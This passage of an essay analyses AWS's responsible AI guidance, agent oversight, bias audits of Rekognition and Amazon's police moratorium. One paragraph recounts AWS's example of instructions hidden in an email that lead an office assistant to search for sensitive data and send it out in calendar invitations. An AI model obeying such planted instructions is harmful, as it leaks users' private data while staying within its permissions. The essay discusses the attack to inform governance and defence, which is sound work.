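2. Assess benefits and risks. It considers teachers and students who don't use the assistant as well as those who do.
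3. Define release criteria. It decides how often teachers must rate the suggestions as helpful, overall and for each group of students.
4. Design datasets. It collects essays from many kinds of schools and keeps some aside for testing.
5. Design the system. It adds filters, limits on help and a way to reach a person.
6. Make the release decision. It compares the test results with the criteria it set earlier.
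7. Guide users. It tells schools which subjects and age groups the tests covered.
8. Monitor and retire the product. It watches for new problems and plans what will happen to stored essays when the service closes.

The Lens covers release criteria and plans for retiring the product, both of which are missing from Wynn's post. AWS also recommends a narrow use case because its risks are easier to identify and test. Like Wynn, AWS warns about "costly late-stage changes" without estimating their cost.

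AWS intends the Lens for applications with a specific purpose, not for general-purpose models. It describes the contents as considerations, not recommendations or requirements, and tells readers not to use them as a compliance checklist. Builders decide which questions are relevant. This flexibility makes sense for a guide that covers so many kinds of product, but a team close to its launch date could dismiss an awkward question as irrelevant. A company can guard against that by making the team write down its reasons and having someone outside the team read them.

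### When the product can act

The writing assistant only makes suggestions, but an AI agent can also take actions, such as sending a message or submitting a form. Agents are now the center of AWS's plans. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, reported that AWS chief executive Matt Garman presented changes for agents across the company's products at the re:Invent conference on December 1, 2026, with governance, monitoring and security as a key focus.

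AWS has a separate Agentic AI Lens for AI agents. Its *Appendix A* lists 41 questions and 150 best practices, 90 of which AWS labels high risk, meaning they are the most unwise to skip. The practices include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping a way to return to an earlier version, and requiring a person's approval for critical decisions. None of the 150 titles mentions fairness or bias, so a company building an agent would also need the Responsible AI Lens. Wynn is not among the 30 people named on AWS's *Contributors* page.

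AWS's *Conclusion* to the Agentic AI Lens recommends matching human oversight to the risk of each action. If the writing assistant became an agent, it could correct a spelling mistake on its own, notify the student when it reorganized a draft, and wait for the student's approval before submitting the essay. This protects against some serious mistakes without constantly interrupting the student. But someone has to judge the risk of each action correctly, and a student who gets too many approval requests may stop reading them.

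Agents can also cause harm while staying within their permissions. AWS's *Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions?* gives the example of an office assistant with access to email, a calendar and customer records. An attacker hides instructions in an email. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant follows the hidden instructions, searches for sensitive data and sends it out in calendar invitations. Ordinary security software might not detect the attack, because the assistant had permission for each step.

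The AWS Generative AI Innovation Center, a different team from Wynn's, made a product called AI Risk Intelligence to find such weaknesses. It compares a system's documents, settings and company policies with the controls in a chosen standard. It repeats each evaluation several times and sends the case to a person if the answers vary too much. Consistent answers can still be wrong, especially if the documents describe a safeguard that nobody has tested.

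In AWS's example, the office assistant passed just over half of the controls. The evaluation found eight critical and seven high-severity problems, yet the overall risk rating was only "Medium". A single score can hide the failures that matter most, as with the cosmetics company's 92.5%, so a manager deciding whether to launch should read the critical findings first.

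## Does the approach work?

### What would count as success

A company that follows Wynn's advice could hope that its AI will do less harm, that its systems' errors will differ less between groups, and that it will change or cancel projects it would otherwise have launched.

Harm is hard to count, because a company that opens a good complaints channel will hear about more problems in the first year even if its products have improved. Only the company has records of the projects it cancelled, and a company that never cancels a project may have chosen its projects well or may never have considered whether to cancel one. Gaps between groups are the easiest to check, since outsiders can test a product on sale, but a test covers only the groups and tasks the testers chose.

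Researchers have measured little of the approach's effect. Controlled experiments are rare, and Smith and colleagues asked product managers about their practices, not about how their products performed. A large company could run a better test by introducing its program to product teams in random order over a year. Outside testers would compare the products of teams that had started the program with those of teams still waiting. This would separate the program's effect from general improvements in AI over the same period.

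### What business leaders planned

AWS also commissioned the research firm Morning Consult to poll US business leaders in late 2023, and released the results around that year's re:Invent conference. Of those polled, 47% planned to invest more in responsible AI in 2024 than in 2023, and 10% planned to invest less. Tech Brew reported that three in five agreed that companies would come to see responsible AI as a "business imperative", while 16% disagreed and 24% were unsure. Kerravala (2023), in *AWS Study Finds Increasing Focus on Responsible AI*, added that 46% expected their boards to ask for a plan.

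Only a quarter of companies had begun to plan for responsible AI, and 63% of respondents said their company had no dedicated team, according to AWSInsider's *AWS-Backed Survey Finds Orgs Lagging on 'Responsible AI' Despite Risk*. While 39% intended to offer training, another 39% did not. AWS blamed the lag on the speed of the technology and a lack of education.

Wynn took the poll as a sign that many organizations believed in the work. She also suspected that they were preparing for regulation, but said this came from her conversations with customers, not the poll.

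The poll records managers' opinions and plans, and a seller of AI services paid for it. It can't show whether the 47% spent the money, let alone whether any system became fairer. Managers also lose nothing by agreeing with the statement about a business imperative, which contrasted the imperative with a "nice to have", almost the phrase Wynn later used with Sweeney.

When asked who was responsible for responsible AI, 29% of respondents named the vendors and 27% named the businesses that use AI. AWS tells customers to test its services for their own uses, so if a manager leaves the matter to AWS, those tests may not get done.

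### Whether responsibility pays

Wynn told MENA Tech that one of the biggest risks she sees is the belief that responsibility and innovation are opposites. People who think they have to choose will "just run fast", she said, and that is when they harm customers. In Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson also denied that there was a "choice between progress and safety". The spokesperson said that AI labs should release models only when they are safe, but did not call for the industry to slow down.

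Wynn's case rests on trust, missed customers and legal costs. In 2023, Tech Brew asked her about a Gallup poll in which many Americans said they did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly. She recommended that companies publish a responsible AI strategy and be open about how their products perform. Performance figures give customers much more to check than a strategy does, because a careless company can publish the same strategy.

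Besides the European Union's fines, Wynn pointed to legal risks from some US states' rules on automated hiring decisions. Managers disagree about the size of the risk. In the AWS poll, 35% thought that neglecting responsible AI could cost their company at least $1 million or endanger the business, and 17% thought it would cost nothing. The threat of a fine doesn't make every safeguard profitable. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and removes a 5% chance of a $20 million fine. It prevents an average of $1 million in fines, less than it costs, so a company that cares only about money will skip it.

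The argument about missed customers is sound when the people a product fails might buy it. A cosmetics company that recommends the wrong shade to darker-skinned shoppers loses their business. But when a police department buys facial recognition software, the person the software wrongly identifies is not a customer. Protecting that person may cost the seller a sale. Amazon has faced this conflict with Rekognition, an AWS service that analyzes images and video.

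### The Rekognition audit

In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men's faces from women's. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on updated versions of the software in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police.

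The researchers used photographs of members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. They sent the photographs to each service, as any paying developer could, and compared error rates for four groups: lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The table gives the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between each company's best and worst groups.

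| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Its overall error rate was only 8.7%.

All three companies in the first study released new versions of their software within seven months of it. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the new versions made far fewer errors on the faces the software had handled worst. This is good evidence for Wynn's view that a fairer product can also be a better one.

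The audit gives less support to Wynn's claim that late repairs are hard. These products were already on the market, and Microsoft nearly closed its gap, though IBM's remained large. The audit doesn't show what the repairs cost or whether a better initial design would have been cheaper. But a company that has already launched a biased product shouldn't assume it is too late to fix it.

### Amazon's objections

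Matt Wood, who managed AI at AWS, called the research misleading and made four main objections to it in AWS's January 2019 post *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood first said that the researchers had tested the wrong function. Rekognition's facial analysis guesses features such as gender, while its facial recognition, which police use to look for suspects, estimates whether two pictures show the same person. Wood was right that an error rate for one doesn't give the error rate for the other. But Raji and Buolamwini had measured gender classification, which AWS also sold. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms from across the industry. When the algorithms checked one face against another, false match rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces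 than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. These results make the researchers' concern about police use reasonable, though they don't establish how Rekognition performed.

Wood also said the version the researchers tested was out of date, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. They ran their test that August, so their result applies to the version customers were using at the time.

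Wood's third objection was that the researchers had not said what confidence score they required. Rekognition gives each answer such a score, and the minimum chosen can change a result a great deal. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women when it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 17%. But a company that drops the uncertain answers should also report how many it dropped from each group. Otherwise, software that often fails to give a usable answer for darker-skinned women can still appear as accurate for them as for everyone else.

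Wood also cited Amazon's own test of the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy. With that many people, it could hardly have missed a gap of 31 points, so the new version probably did better, at least on those photographs. Wood didn't publish the error rate for each group, so readers can't judge the size of any remaining gap.

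A later audit by outsiders supports part of his account. *Saving Face* (2020) used a different set of photographs and found a gap of only half a percentage point in Amazon's gender classification. It also tested the accuracy of the software's age estimates, which the earlier audits had not examined, and found a gap of 29.1 points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. Microsoft's results showed the same pattern.

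So Amazon's gap was small on the task that had brought it bad publicity and large on a task that had not. To avoid this, a company should test every function it sells, including the ones outsiders haven't looked at yet.

### The police moratorium

On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. Protests against police brutality had spread across the United States after the killing of George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest. In May 2021, Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* reported that the company had extended the moratorium until further notice.

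The moratorium was still in the AWS service terms in May 2026, but it is narrower than the original announcement suggested. It bars police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. They may still compare faces to look for missing people and use Rekognition's other functions. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms and found that the words "criminal investigations" first appeared on June 26, 2020, about two weeks after the announcement.

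The wording became important in January 2024, when a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was using Rekognition. The list described a project to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images, and didn't mention faces. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the FBI. A spokesperson answered that Amazon had not relaxed it and that nothing in the list showed a violation, but didn't say whether it covered federal agencies.

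A former employee has also accused Amazon of breaking the moratorium by selling facial recognition to British police. In June 2024, Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported the claim, which rested on unverified documents. Amazon initially argued mainly that a voluntary moratorium is not a legal obligation, and AWS later denied the claim.

### Who brought the change about

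Wynn told MENA Tech that with the moratorium, AWS decided "the risk and potential for misuse outweighed the benefits, so we declined". She presents the decision as responsible AI working as it should.

Amazon's 2022 proxy statement to shareholders gives some support for this account. Amazon said that in early 2020, before the moratorium, it had "spent significant resources" reviewing its terms for law enforcement and had consulted police customers and civil society groups. The terms still include conditions of this kind. If a match could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on it. Agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations must tell the public that they do. Except in an emergency, they also need an independent review, such as a court order, before they follow a particular person for a sustained period.

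But these are conditions for selling to police, and a company about to stop those sales would have had little reason to write them. Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, had defended police use. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* quoted him saying that the vast majority of departments followed Amazon's guidance and that Amazon would cut off any that used the service irresponsibly.

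Outside pressure had been building for much longer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned against Amazon's sales to police for over two years, and nearly 100 other organizations had joined it in 2018. The ACLU later said that face recognition had already led to the false arrest of several Black men. Amazon acted as IBM and Microsoft were making similar announcements.

Given the timing, outside pressure seems to have been the main cause of the moratorium. Internal work probably shaped the conditions in the terms, and it may have made executives more ready to act. Amazon gave no explanation when it extended the moratorium, so outsiders cannot check whether it weighed risks against benefits the way Wynn describes.

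"Declined" also gives Amazon too much credit. Amazon had released Rekognition more than three years before the moratorium, and police were already using it. By Wynn's standard, the company should have asked who might be harmed before it sold face comparison to any police department. The moratorium did pass one test of success, because Amazon gave up a use it had been defending and has kept the restriction in its terms for six years. But it is better evidence that campaigning and public audits work than that a program inside the company does.

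### Rules that the company doesn't write

Wynn expects the law to lag behind technology, because legislators have to build consensus and vote, but she thinks laws that target harms can last. A rule against unfairly rejecting job applicants, for example, would cover a simple scoring formula, a language model, and whatever replaces them.

Harm can be hard to prove, though. A man arrested after a false match may never learn that software identified him. It is easier to find out whether a police department used face comparison, which Amazon's moratorium forbids. The moratorium, Wynn's favorite example of a responsible decision, restricts a particular technique. She thinks rules of this kind will age badly, but this one has lasted well so far. A good law on facial recognition could combine the two approaches by restricting the riskiest uses and requiring police to disclose the rest, so that people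 can show when the technology has harmed them.

Slow lawmaking also has an advantage, because Congress would have to debate and vote before weakening a law, while Amazon can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. That September, Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that some members of Congress want federal agencies to get explicit authorization from Congress before using biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. Such a law would cover the federal agencies that Amazon's moratorium doesn't mention.

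### Garman's emergency brake

Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, described a blog post from November 23, 2026, by Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS. Garman compared a kill switch for AI to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort while depending on good steering, suspension and ordinary brakes. He wants developers to stress test their controls, monitor models continuously and give an AI agent no more permissions than the person operating it. He also warned that "hype" about AI safety could distract leaders from this work.

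Garman and Wynn agree that a company should build safety in from the start, but they disagree somewhat about trust. Garman wrote that "trust isn’t built by making promises about our intentions", while Wynn's first suggestion to companies in 2023 was to publish a statement of commitment. Garman has the better argument, but it also applies to the moratorium, which is a promise that outsiders have few ways to check.

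Wynn's approach addresses whether a company should sell a system for a given use at all, which Garman's engineering does not. Even if better engineering made face comparison equally accurate for everyone, police could still use it to track people who attend a protest. Amazon dealt with that risk in 2020 by stopping police use, an emergency measure it needed because nobody had decided earlier whether to sell the system for that purpose.

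AWS sells the kind of controls that Garman recommends. Faisal (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent* that on December 1, eight days after his post, Garman introduced Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within rules a company has written. His advice may still be right, but customers should ask for test results before they rely on it.

They should ask the same of Amazon's own models. In a report to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, Amazon wrote that it tests its Nova models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards before releasing any model that reaches one. Amazon chose the thresholds and ran the tests itself. Outsiders had to test Rekognition with their own photographs to find the gap in its age estimates.
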